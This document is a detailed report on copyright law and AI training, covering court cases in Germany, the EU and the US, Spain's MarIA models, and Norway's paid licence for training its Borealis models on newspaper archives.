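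Kneschke's case against LAION is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said that the download was a reproduction and that the open question was whether an exception justified it. AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) reports that Kneschke's lawyer denied that comparing one picture with one caption was mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining because it produces information about whether picture and text agree. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the judges to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision but cites no official source.

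The Court of Justice has one case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the court to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He addressed them anyway and, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), concluded that Article 4 usually covers training, provided that developers do not collect from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion does not bind the court, and Szpunar describes some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional.

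A Munich court set a limit on Article 4 on 11 November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could repeat. The order in LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) covers copies inside the models as well as in the chatbot's answers. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that memorised lyrics are reproductions that stay in the model and serve no continuing mining purpose. If higher courts agree, a library will need to test whether any model it publishes repeats passages from the collection.

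### MarIA: training on Spain's web archive

Spain's national library has crawled the web since 2009 and does not need site owners' permission. People can read the archive only at the library or one of its regional partners. In 2021 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, used the archive to train MarIA, a family of Spanish language models that anyone could download.

In *MarIA: Spanish Language Models*, Asier Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues describe reducing 59 terabytes of WARC files, from crawls between 2009 and 2019, to 570 gigabytes of Spanish text. That is about 135 billion words and roughly 1% of the original volume. Their software first extracted the text, split it into sentences, kept the Spanish and discarded malformed sentences and repeated passages, which left 2 terabytes. Removing duplicates across the whole collection then cut the text by more than two-thirds,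 probably in large part because a yearly crawl copies the same unchanged pages again and again. Those copies are valuable to a historian who wants to know when a page changed, but a developer has to pay to remove them.

The team trained RoBERTa models to fill in hidden words, which suits them to tasks such as classifying documents, and GPT-2 models to predict the next word, which lets them write text. MarIA generally did better than earlier Spanish models on nine existing test sets and a new one for answering questions.

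Later tests were less favourable. In *Lessons learned from the evaluation of Spanish Language Models* (2023), Rodrigo Agerri and Eneko Agirre compared Spanish models with large companies' multilingual models, which earlier comparisons had left out. The multilingual models did better, and some Spanish models trained on much less text than MarIA were competitive with it. A large national archive was evidently not enough to produce the best model in the national language, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

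MarIA also had an uncertain legal basis. Spain did not write Articles 3 and 4 into its law until November 2021, after the first models had come out. Article 3 would now suit a national library and a public research centre. The team released the models but kept the corpus private, so the public could use the models from anywhere but could read the archive only on site. This arrangement satisfies the deposit rules only if the models do not contain the archived pages, and the Munich court ruled against OpenAI on that question.

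Sweden's national library trained a smaller model in 2020, mostly on digitised newspapers, with some electronic deposits. Spain has since moved to larger projects. In January 2025 its government presented ALIA, a family of open models that the Barcelona centre trained on text in 35 European languages. The culture ministry had proposed an extended collective licence for AI training, under which a body representing rightsholders could also license the works of non-members. Authors' groups objected, and the ministry withdrew the draft that January.

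### Valancourt Books and the limits of compulsory deposit

In the United States, a deposit duty has come into conflict with the Constitution. Section 407 of the Copyright Act requires the copyright owner of a published work to give the Library of Congress two copies of the best edition within three months. An owner who ignores a written demand faces a fine of up to $250 per work plus the retail price of the copies, and a further $2,500 for wilful or repeated refusal.

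Valancourt Books, a small press in Virginia, republishes rare and forgotten fiction and prints copies to order. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of 341 of its books and later shortened the list. Valancourt said it could not afford to give them away, offered to sell them at cost, and sued. A district court sided with the government, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* in August 2023.

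The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The appeals court relied on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, just as seizing land would be. Printed books are also personal property, so demanding them without payment was a taking unless the publisher received something in return.

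The government argued that the publisher received copyright in return. This would have been a good answer under the early American statutes, which required authors to deposit copies to secure full protection. But copyright now arises automatically as soon as someone writes a work down, and owners keep it whether or not they deposit. The government replied that an owner who did not want to deposit could give up copyright. The judges found no simple, free way to do so, and the Copyright Office had not told Valancourt of one. They held that the demand on Valancourt was unconstitutional, without needing to decide whether it also violated free speech.

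The ruling leaves much of American deposit law intact. Authors who register their works still have to send copies, because registration is voluntary and brings benefits, such as the right to sue for infringement of an American work. The court also did not decide that copying a website is a taking. A crawler leaves the publisher with every page, so the rule about physical objects does not obviously apply. The legal issues for American web archives are instead copyright and fair use.

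It is harder to say whether a law requiring companies to deposit datasets would be a taking. Sending a file costs little and leaves the company with its own copy, unlike handing over books or raisins. But a dataset can be a trade secret, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets in data can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the government safety data in order to register pesticides. The Court found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing how the government might use it, because it received a valuable registration in exchange. An American legislature would therefore face less legal risk if it paid for the data or made deposit a condition of something companies choose to seek, such as a research grant or a public contract. An unpaid demand on every company that holds useful data would be much more open to challenge,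 especially if the state then passed the data to competitors.

European constitutions also protect property, but European courts have been more willing to accept free deposit. In 1981 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the general duty to give a copy to a library, but found it disproportionate to require free copies of expensive works with small print runs. By that reasoning, a European data deposit law could require most publishers to deliver files for free, but it would have to compensate those that faced heavy costs to prepare the data.

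## Norway: paying to train language models on a deposit collection

Norway pays its newspapers 45 million kroner a year, roughly €4 million, so that the National Library can train language models on their articles and give the models away. The Spanish team that built MarIA had released its models without buying a licence. The Norwegian government first commissioned an experiment to measure how much copyrighted text improves a model, and Norway reached its agreement in about two years.

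### From a complaint to a commission

The library's collection was unusually complete. It holds 95% of its books and 85% of its newspapers in digital form, according to slides by Brygfjeld (2025), a member of its staff. Most of this material came through legal deposit. Where scans were poor or articles were behind a paywall, the library made agreements with newspaper groups and broadcasters.

In November 2023, rightsholders' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers used their members' works to train generative AI. The Ministry of Culture and Equality responded on 8 December by asking the library to investigate what copyrighted material was worth in training. It also asked the library to consider a compensation scheme based on the results and to let authors' and publishers' organisations follow the work. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) reproduces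 the ministry's letter in *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content* (2024). NTNU, the library and the University of Oslo ran the project, which they named Mímir, and had six months to finish it. They kept the design of the compensation scheme outside the project.

### How the Mímir experiment worked

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the two training corpora the researchers built. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words in 60.2 million documents, including web text, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports, out-of-copyright books, and some newspapers whose publishers had already agreed to language-technology uses. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion words in 125.3 million documents. Its main additions were about 18 billion words from books and 9 billion from newspapers, all under publishers' control.

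The team then trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). This took 270,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single graphics processor. Four of the models allowed a direct comparison between the corpora. For each corpus, the team trained one model from scratch and made another by further training Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Each model processed the same amount of text, which meant about three passes through the base corpus or two through the extended corpus.

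To test particular types of text, the researchers made nine more models by taking the one trained from scratch on the base corpus and training it further on fiction, newspapers or some other part of the publishers' material. The remaining four models are the four main models with extra training on nearly 5,000 written instructions with suitable answers.

The test suite had 28 tasks covering Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian. The researchers grouped the tasks into nine skills, scored each skill from 0 to 100 and added the scores. For each task, they used a model's best result across several prompts and different numbers of worked examples.

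| Skill | Base, from scratch | Extended, from scratch | Base, on Mistral | Extended, on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
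| Summarisation | 32.5 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| Total | 414.0 | 441.8 | 480.3 | 483.0 |

The extended corpus raised the total by 6.7% among the models trained from scratch. Norwegian language, summarisation and sentiment analysis account for more than 90% of that gain. Among the models that started from Mistral, the gain was only 0.6%, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant. The paper's separate ranking also reverses the order of the two Mistral-based models on two skills, so the difference between them is probably too small to rely on.

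Instruction training further reduced the extended corpus's advantage, to 2.9% for models trained from scratch and 0.1% for those based on Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the effect on Mistral-based models may be small because they had already learned from so much text that more adds little, or because Mistral had trained on similar Norwegian material. Nobody outside Mistral can check the second explanation, because the company has not disclosed its training data.

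### Which texts helped

The next table shows the results of training the base model further on one type of text. The last column compares each model's total with the base model's 414.0.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% |
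| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

Newspapers gave nearly the largest gain with far fewer words than the combinations that included books. They raised the score for Norwegian language by 52% and for translation by 27%, but scores fell on fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and summarisation.

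The paper names fiction as the only type of text that lowered the total score, although its detailed scores show a loss from translated books too. Fiction and translated books probably overlap, since publishers translate many novels. The model trained with fiction produced the most varied writing, with a gain of 7.8% on variation and readability, but it was the worst at grammar and punctuation. *The Mímir Project* (2024), the National Library of Norway's report on the project, calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist who often does without full stops.

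These percentages are only a rough guide to the value of publishers' text. The researchers kept the languages in fixed proportions, so when they added Norwegian books and newspapers they also added more foreign text and code. About 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words in the extended corpus came from open sources, so the 6.7% gain cannot be credited to copyrighted works alone. The nine models in the second table were also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model. No comparison model spent those steps on open text, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

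The fiction result is especially uncertain. To equalise the word counts, the team repeated fiction and translated books more than five times but newspapers only about twice. It does not know whether less repetition would have given the same pattern. The tests did not cover creative writing or plot comprehension, and the library acknowledges that its evaluation may favour commercially valuable tasks that are easy to automate. A novelist could fairly object to a pay scale based on these scores.

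The partners had intended to give away the base corpus and the models trained on it. After the project published results showing that the text was useful for AI, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the older language-technology agreements. Publishers had given permission under those agreements when text seemed to have little commercial value. The team removed about a billion words of newspapers, trained replacement models and released those instead. The replacements performed about as well as the originals.

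### The agreement with Kopinor

In March 2025 the government was still working out principles for paying rightsholders, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025). The library spent that year recruiting staff and negotiating. On 19 December it signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses the use of copyrighted works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* names 23 member organisations, including the journalists' union and the composers' society.

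Clause 2 limits the licence to the text of press publications. It excludes photographs, sound, video, magazines, weeklies and the specialised press. The library may not train or release specialised models that can deliver news services. Under clauses 5 and 6, it may build training corpora, choose which newspapers to use, and train a general model further to improve its quality and reduce its biases.

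Clause 7 lets the library give the trained models to anyone free of charge, on terms set out in an appendix. The published terms, the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), allow commercial use and modification. They bar users from deliberately recreating the training data and from offering services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers. These restrictions also bind anyone who receives a modified model, including a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

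Clause 7 exempts publishers from the ban on news services built on the models if the agreement covers them and they have not opted out. This gives publishers a commercial reason not to withdraw their articles.

The library may not share the corpus. Clause 9 requires a third party to get permission from the rightsholders, and the library will then help deliver the data. Clause 8 mentions Norwegian universities that train models for research, but they can share the results only if the library had separate legal authority to give them the corpus. A private developer still has to negotiate with publishers, although it does not have to collect and clean the text.

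Under clause 16, rightsholders can opt out at any time, but only from future training. They can also list individual articles for removal for privacy, defamation, copyright infringement or any other reason they consider relevant. The library must check the list every three months, delete the articles and record the deletions. The corpus can therefore change four times a year, which makes earlier training runs harder to repeat. The agreement does not require the library to withdraw a model already trained on a deleted article.

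Clause 19 protects the library from too many opt-outs. If an important assumption behind the agreement changes, either party may terminate it immediately or ask to renegotiate, including on price. For the library, one such assumption is that the remaining texts are representative in volume, language, genre and period. The clause sets no thresholds, so the parties could easily disagree about whether losing a large newspaper group, for example, would count as such a change. Most deposit and web-archive rules set out what a library may collect but give it no remedy when the gaps become too large.

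Clause 12 requires the library to watch for breaches of the model licence, send written warnings, end the licence of anyone who ignores them, and keep Kopinor informed. Rightsholders may also sue users directly, with the library's help. The library could find a public chatbot that republishes news fairly easily, but it cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

The annual payment of 45 million kroner rises with consumer prices from 2027. The library reports on the contents of the corpus so that Kopinor can divide the money. Rightsholders keep their rights in the texts but acquire none in the models. The agreement runs for a calendar year at a time. Neither side can end it under the ordinary termination clause before 1 January 2028, so the state has in effect committed at least 90 million kroner. Models that the library has already shared stay available after the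 agreement ends.

### How old must an article be?

The English translation of clause 2 covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication". Read literally, this allows the library to use only articles less than a year old. Kopinor's summary of the agreement describes the opposite rule, under which Kopinor licenses newspaper content more than one year old. The Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), has the same ambiguous wording.

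The summary is right, and the National Library of Norway's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), also describes articles that are a year old or older. In its notes on the licence, the library counts the year back from the date it publishes a model, so the cutoff moves forward with each release. The literal reading would also make little sense, since a corpus of only last year's news could not represent different periods, as expected under clause 19.

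The library has stayed well within the rule. The documentation for *borealis-1b*, a model that the library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, released in May 2026, gives a cutoff of 1 January 2025. The delay protects publishers, who earn most from fresh news, but users who need recent facts have to supply them from another source.

### Extended collective licensing and the Bookshelf

A newspaper archive contains the work of thousands of people, many of whom belong to no organisation that could license their work. An extended collective licence, which Spain considered for AI training, is meant to solve this by also covering non-members. The user makes one payment, and rightsholders who object can opt out.

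Not opting out has different consequences under this system than under a text and data mining exception. The European Audiovisual Observatory, commenting on a Danish licence for AI use, notes that rightsholders who don't opt out of the exception let others mine their work for free, while those who don't opt out of an extended collective licence are entitled to a share of the payment, and the user must comply with the contract.

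Norway had already used such a licence to put books online. Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*, signed in October 2023 to replace one from 2012, lets the library show books published in Norway up to 2005 to anyone with a Norwegian internet address. Readers can view the pages but not download or print them. The library agreed to pay 24.5 million kroner for 2024, with later payments linked to inflation, and Kopinor can withdraw a title if a rightsholder asks. The agreement also forbids using the books to train AI without a specific agreement, except where copyright regulations already allow the library to do so. The parties signed it a month before the rightsholders complained to the government.

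The Bookshelf agreement is also easier to reverse than the newspaper agreement. If it ends, the library must take the protected books off its website. The Bookshelf agreement applies to non-members outright, whereas clause 3 of the newspaper agreement applies to them only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this purpose.

No such approval appears in Kopinor's summary or the library's model documentation, so it is uncertain whether the licence yet covers non-members. Under clause 20, the parties share the cost equally if a court or other authority finds that the extended licence does not cover the use. Kopinor bears the cost of other claims over uses that the library has paid for. The library may also have limited its exposure by using members' newspapers. It labels its licensed corpus MBL, for the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association,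 whose members are newspaper publishers. But a freelance writer in one of those newspapers might not belong to any organisation that Kopinor represents.

### The Borealis models

The library has released models trained under the agreement in two stages. On 26 May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) announced Borealis, a family of models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The library used the licensed articles to make about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs. It also released an "open" version of each model, trained the same way but without those exercises.

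The newspaper exercises were the only difference in the training data between the paired releases, so comparing them is a small test of the exercises' effect. The versions trained with the exercises did slightly better on some measures. The library did not expect larger differences until it trained the models on whole newspaper articles.

Norway's Borealis language models, launched on 10 August 2026, were trained on newspaper text in both the main stage of training and later fine-tuning, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, the company that runs Norway's national supercomputers. A larger preview model, built on Google's Gemma 4, followed on 21 August. Its documentation, NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, gives the size of each source in the training corpus but no test scores, so it does not show how much the licensed text improved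 the model.

Newspapers supply 3.5 billion of the corpus's 35.9 billion words, about 10%, before the library repeats texts in smaller languages to give them more weight. They supply 29% of the words in Nynorsk, which far fewer people write than Bokmål. The licensed newspapers contain only about 82,000 words in Sámi languages, although the agreement is meant to support both Norwegian and Sámi models. The library therefore has to rely almost entirely on other sources for Sámi, and paying the same newspapers more would not change that.

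### What the price buys

The agreement sets a lump sum of 45 million kroner a year, with no price per article or word. Mímir's newspaper collection contained 46.8 million documents and 9.0 billion words. If the library had licensed the same collection, the annual price would be about one krone per article, or 5,000 kroner per million words.

The newspaper corpus behind the August preview is much smaller, at 3.54 billion words, so the same payment comes to about 12,700 kroner per million words, two and a half times as much. If its articles average 192 words, as Mímir's documents do, there are about 18.4 million of them, at roughly 2.45 kroner each. The library has not explained the smaller size, which could be due to opt-outs, stricter cleaning or a narrower choice of newspapers.

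Both calculations describe an average price. Adding another million words would cost the library nothing, and opt-outs do not reduce the payment unless the parties renegotiate. The payment also recurs. The agreement would be expensive for a developer that trained only one model, but the library can train as many as it likes, and any company or public body may use the models free of charge. On 18 November 2026 the publishers' association, MBL, announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) that the first 45 million kroner was ready for distribution to newspapers.

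### Objections from developers and rightsholders

In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) welcomed the payment to newspapers but questioned the claim that Borealis gives Norway digital sovereignty, because the underlying model comes from Google, an American company. Wilfred Østgulen, the library's IT director, had said at the August launch that the library had to build on Google's models to have any chance. The library's computing estimate supports his view, since fine-tuning the first Borealis models took about 0.015% of the computing Google had spent on the largest Gemma 3 model. Norway controls its own texts, the later training and where the model runs. Control over where it runs matters to a hospital with confidential records. However, Norway cannot inspect the data Gemma was trained on.

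Building on Gemma also weakens the economic case for the licence. In the Mímir experiment, publishers' text added almost nothing to models that started from Mistral, and Borealis uses the same approach with newer and stronger starting models. However, the library's May results showed slight gains from a small amount of newspaper text, and the library can now give extra weight to Nynorsk, whereas Mímir kept the proportions of the languages fixed. Both are reasons to repeat the test with the August models. Until the library publishes that comparison, the payment is easier to defend as fair treatment of newspapers than as a way to improve the models.

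The agreement's preamble and clause 11 are also in tension over copyright. The preamble describes generative AI from global technology companies as largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works, but clause 11 leaves aside any earlier training of the library's base models. A Norwegian newspaper whose articles Google had used would be paid for the library's training but not for Google's.

Developers have reason to complain about access. The library concedes that its licence does not meet the usual definition of open source, because it restricts how people may use the models. In response, it released the open versions alongside the restricted ones in May, so developers could avoid the newspaper terms by giving up a small improvement. They still cannot obtain the newspaper corpus, so they cannot repeat the training or check the articles for gaps. MarIA's corpus was closed too, but the Norwegian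 library publishes word counts for each source and language, so readers can at least see problems such as the shortage of Sámi text.

Rightsholders worry that a model may repeat their articles. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) accepts that language models can reproduce training data, especially when someone deliberately tries to extract it. The library says it follows best practice to prevent this, and it relies on the licence to forbid such attempts. But a ban does not remove a memorised article from a model, and the Munich court treated memorised lyrics as copies in the model. Norwegian publishers are better protected by having agreed to the models' release in advance, which the songwriters in Munich had not done.

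Book authors have no equivalent agreement. Kopinor's *Copyright notice* advises rightsholders to reserve their rights expressly, including in the source code of their websites, if they do not want AI developers to use their works.

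## The Internet Archive in court

British deposit libraries copy under an Act of Parliament, and Norway's National Library pays for a licence. The Internet Archive had no such law or licence to rely on when it scanned more than three million copyrighted books and lent out the scans, so it relied on fair use. Four publishers sued and won. The appeals court that ruled against the Archive had earlier allowed Google and a group of university libraries to scan millions of whole books so that people could search them. American judges now draw on both lines of cases when they decide whether AI developers may train on copyrighted works.

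American deposit law did not help the Archive, because it requires copies to be deposited only with the Library of Congress. Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries make a few copies to preserve or replace a work, but it does not cover scanning for general lending.

### Controlled digital lending

The Archive opened its Free Digital Library in 2011. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, described how the library worked. A partner organisation acquired used print books, mostly from the bookseller Better World Books, and sent them to the Archive for scanning. The paper copies then went into shipping containers. Anyone with a free account could borrow up to ten scans for up to 14 days each and read them in a browser or as an encrypted file.

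Until 2018 the Archive lent each title to no more people at once than it had paper copies in storage. It called this controlled digital lending. The argument is that a library may lend a book it owns, and that the publisher is no worse off if the reader receives a scan while the paper copy stays on the shelf. Britain's one-terminal rule for deposited works follows similar reasoning, but Parliament had approved it, and no American court had endorsed controlled digital lending.

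In 2018 the Archive began counting partner libraries' books toward its own lending limit. The libraries sent in lists of print books they were not lending out, and the Archive allowed one more simultaneous loan for each listed title that it had already scanned. By December 2021, 62 libraries were taking part.

When schools and libraries closed in March 2020, the Archive dropped the limit. Its National Emergency Library ran from 24 March to 16 June and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued on 1 June. They listed 127 books, all of which they also sold or licensed as e-books. The emergency library may have prompted the suit, but the publishers also challenged the Archive's ordinary lending, in which 5.9 million users borrowed about 70,000 books a day.

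### The four factors in *Hachette*

A trial judge ruled for the publishers in March 2023. On appeal, the Archive's only defence to infringement was fair use, which it had to prove. On 4 September 2024, three appeals judges agreed that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers, although they rejected part of the trial judge's reasoning.

**Purpose of the use.** Courts first ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or has a different purpose from the original. The Archive argued that it made lending more efficient and let writers link directly to a book. The judges answered that people used the scans to read the books, just as they used the originals. An e-book made from a printed book is a derivative work, and the right to make one belongs to the copyright owner. The Supreme Court had also tightened the test between the two rulings, in a 2023 case about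 Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* notes that this decision put much weight on whether a copy can substitute for the original.

Courts also ask whether the use is commercial, and the appeals judges disagreed with the trial judge on this. He had held that the lending was commercial because the Archive asked for donations on its website and earned a share when readers bought a book through a link to Better World Books. The Second Circuit held that it was not, because the Archive charged nothing for loans, nearly every page of its site had a donation link, and the income from book sales was too loosely connected to the copying. The trial judge's view would have made it hard for non-profits to raise money while making fair use of anyone's work. The Archive still lost on this factor because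 the judges gave more weight to the lending's lack of a new purpose.

Fair use depends partly on the nature of the copied work, and it leaves more room for copying factual works than creative ones. The Archive called this factor neutral because the 127 books included non-fiction. The judges replied that copyright protects the way an author explains facts, including in a guide to wind power.

The Archive copied whole books, but the judges did not weigh the amount taken on that basis alone. They also looked at how much of each book the public received, which was all of it.

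Two experts for the Archive studied whether its lending had hurt the market for the books. Rasmus Jørgensen looked at OverDrive, the service through which many libraries lend licensed e-books. Loans there fell after the emergency library closed, although they should have risen if the Archive had been taking readers from OverDrive. Hachette's sales of the disputed titles also fell, by 21% in print and 29% for e-books. Imke Reimers found no statistically significant evidence that the lending had harmed the books' Amazon sales rankings.

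The judges found this evidence too weak. Demand for e-books had surged during the lockdown and dropped as public places reopened, and Jørgensen had no model to separate that change from the effect of the closure. Reimers had studied only the rankings of print editions, which may not match revenue. The publishers produced no sales analysis of their own, but the judges thought it "self-evident" that free copies would displace paid ones if other organisations did the same.

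Neither side therefore measured the harm, and the burden of proof decided the issue. The D.C. Circuit had treated a similar gap in evidence differently in 2023, in a case about Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts technical standards that governments have written into law. After fifteen years of free posting, the standards bodies could not show a loss, and the court counted that against them. The Second Circuit distinguished the case because standards bodies keep issuing new versions that customers must buy, whereas a novel does not change.

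### The injunction and the end of the case

The trial court's judgment of August 2023 permanently barred the Archive from distributing any of the four publishers' books that were available for electronic licensing, not only the 127 titles. The Archive could still lend books that the publishers had never issued in digital form. On appeal, it asked to continue at least the loans backed by its own paper copies. The judges refused because they thought the fair use analysis would be much the same.

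Under an agreement with the Association of American Publishers, the Archive also removes books when member publishers other than the four companies ask. In 2024 it said it had withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending. That December it announced it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, which ended the case.

### The Great 78 Project

The Archive's second large copyright case concerned music. Its Great 78 Project set out to digitise more than 400,000 shellac records from the early twentieth century and let people listen to them online for free, according to beSpacific's *Internet Archive and Universal Music Group Settle Copyright Battle*. In August 2023 Universal, Capitol, Concord, Sony and Arista sued the Archive over recordings by artists such as Frank Sinatra and Billie Holiday.

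*Rolling Stone* reported that $621 million was at stake, according to the Wikipedia article *Universal Music Group v. Internet Archive*. American copyright owners can claim a fixed amount for each work without proving a loss, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At that rate, $621 million would cover about 4,140 recordings, or roughly 1% of the collection.

The two sides told the court on 15 September 2025 that they had settled, so no judge decided whether the project was fair use. The Archive's Chris Freeland called the terms confidential in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright lawsuit against Internet Archive*, and outsiders do not know whether the Archive paid anything.

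In such claims, a court must waive the fixed damages if a non-profit library or archive reasonably believed that its copying was fair use. The waiver covers only the making of copies, so a library that also streams or distributes them to the public cannot count on it.

### Copying whole books for search

HathiTrust is a shared digital library that American universities created, largely from books Google had scanned from their shelves. Users could search the full text of more than ten million works. If a book was in copyright and the copyright owner had not given permission, the search showed only the page numbers where a word appeared and how often it appeared. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that fair use covered both the search and giving the full text to readers whose disabilities prevented them from using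 print.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went further, because Google is a company and showed some text. A search in Google Books returned up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently hid some passages to prevent users from piecing a book together. The Authors Guild's own researchers, after many searches, could recover at most 16% of a book. The court again found fair use. (The parties had tried to settle years earlier, but a judge rejected the terms in 2011.)

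Google and the universities had to copy whole books because a search of partial texts would miss results. They kept those copies from the public, and in 2024 the Second Circuit called this the critical difference from the Archive's lending. Counting how often Victorian novels mention railways produces facts, which copyright does not cover, while borrowing a scan gives a reader the novel itself and less reason to buy it.

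The amount of text matters in distinguishing these two uses. In a 2018 case, the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges accepted that TVEyes had made research more efficient, but its customers could watch nearly everything they wanted without the broadcaster receiving a fee.

Much scientific text mining is closer to search than to lending. MIT's white paper on scholarly content and AI (2026) cites researchers who mined published papers for recipes for making materials, then used the recipes to build a model that suggests new ones. A chemist who uses such a model gets information from the papers but not the papers themselves.

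### The California rulings and the Anthropic settlement

Training a language model resembles search because the developer copies whole works without the public reading the copies, but it also resembles lending because the model can then write text that competes with those works. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that such training was fair use on the facts before them.

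In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Alsup held that this was also fair use, because each scan replaced a copy the company had bought and was not shared outside the company. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a general library, which he held was not fair use.

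In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. *Training on Trial* (2026) identifies two main differences between Chhabria and Alsup. Chhabria did not consider Meta's use of pirated copies decisive. He was also open to a theory of market dilution, in which a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of their sentences. The authors lost largely because they had not presented evidence of such harm. Alsup rejected the theory and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write.

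The piracy finding led to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that rightsholders have claimed 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that some class members objected that the sum was too small, but the judge disagreed. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, the company could have owed more than $72 billion. Anthropic is paying for acquiring the books illegally, so the settlement does not set a price for training on them.

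### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled in a copyright case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies it as the first American appeal on AI training and fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search engine that answered questions in plain language.

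ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 of the headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and found that ROSS had plainly copied 2,243 of them.

Bibas ruled against ROSS in February 2025, and the appeals court affirmed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

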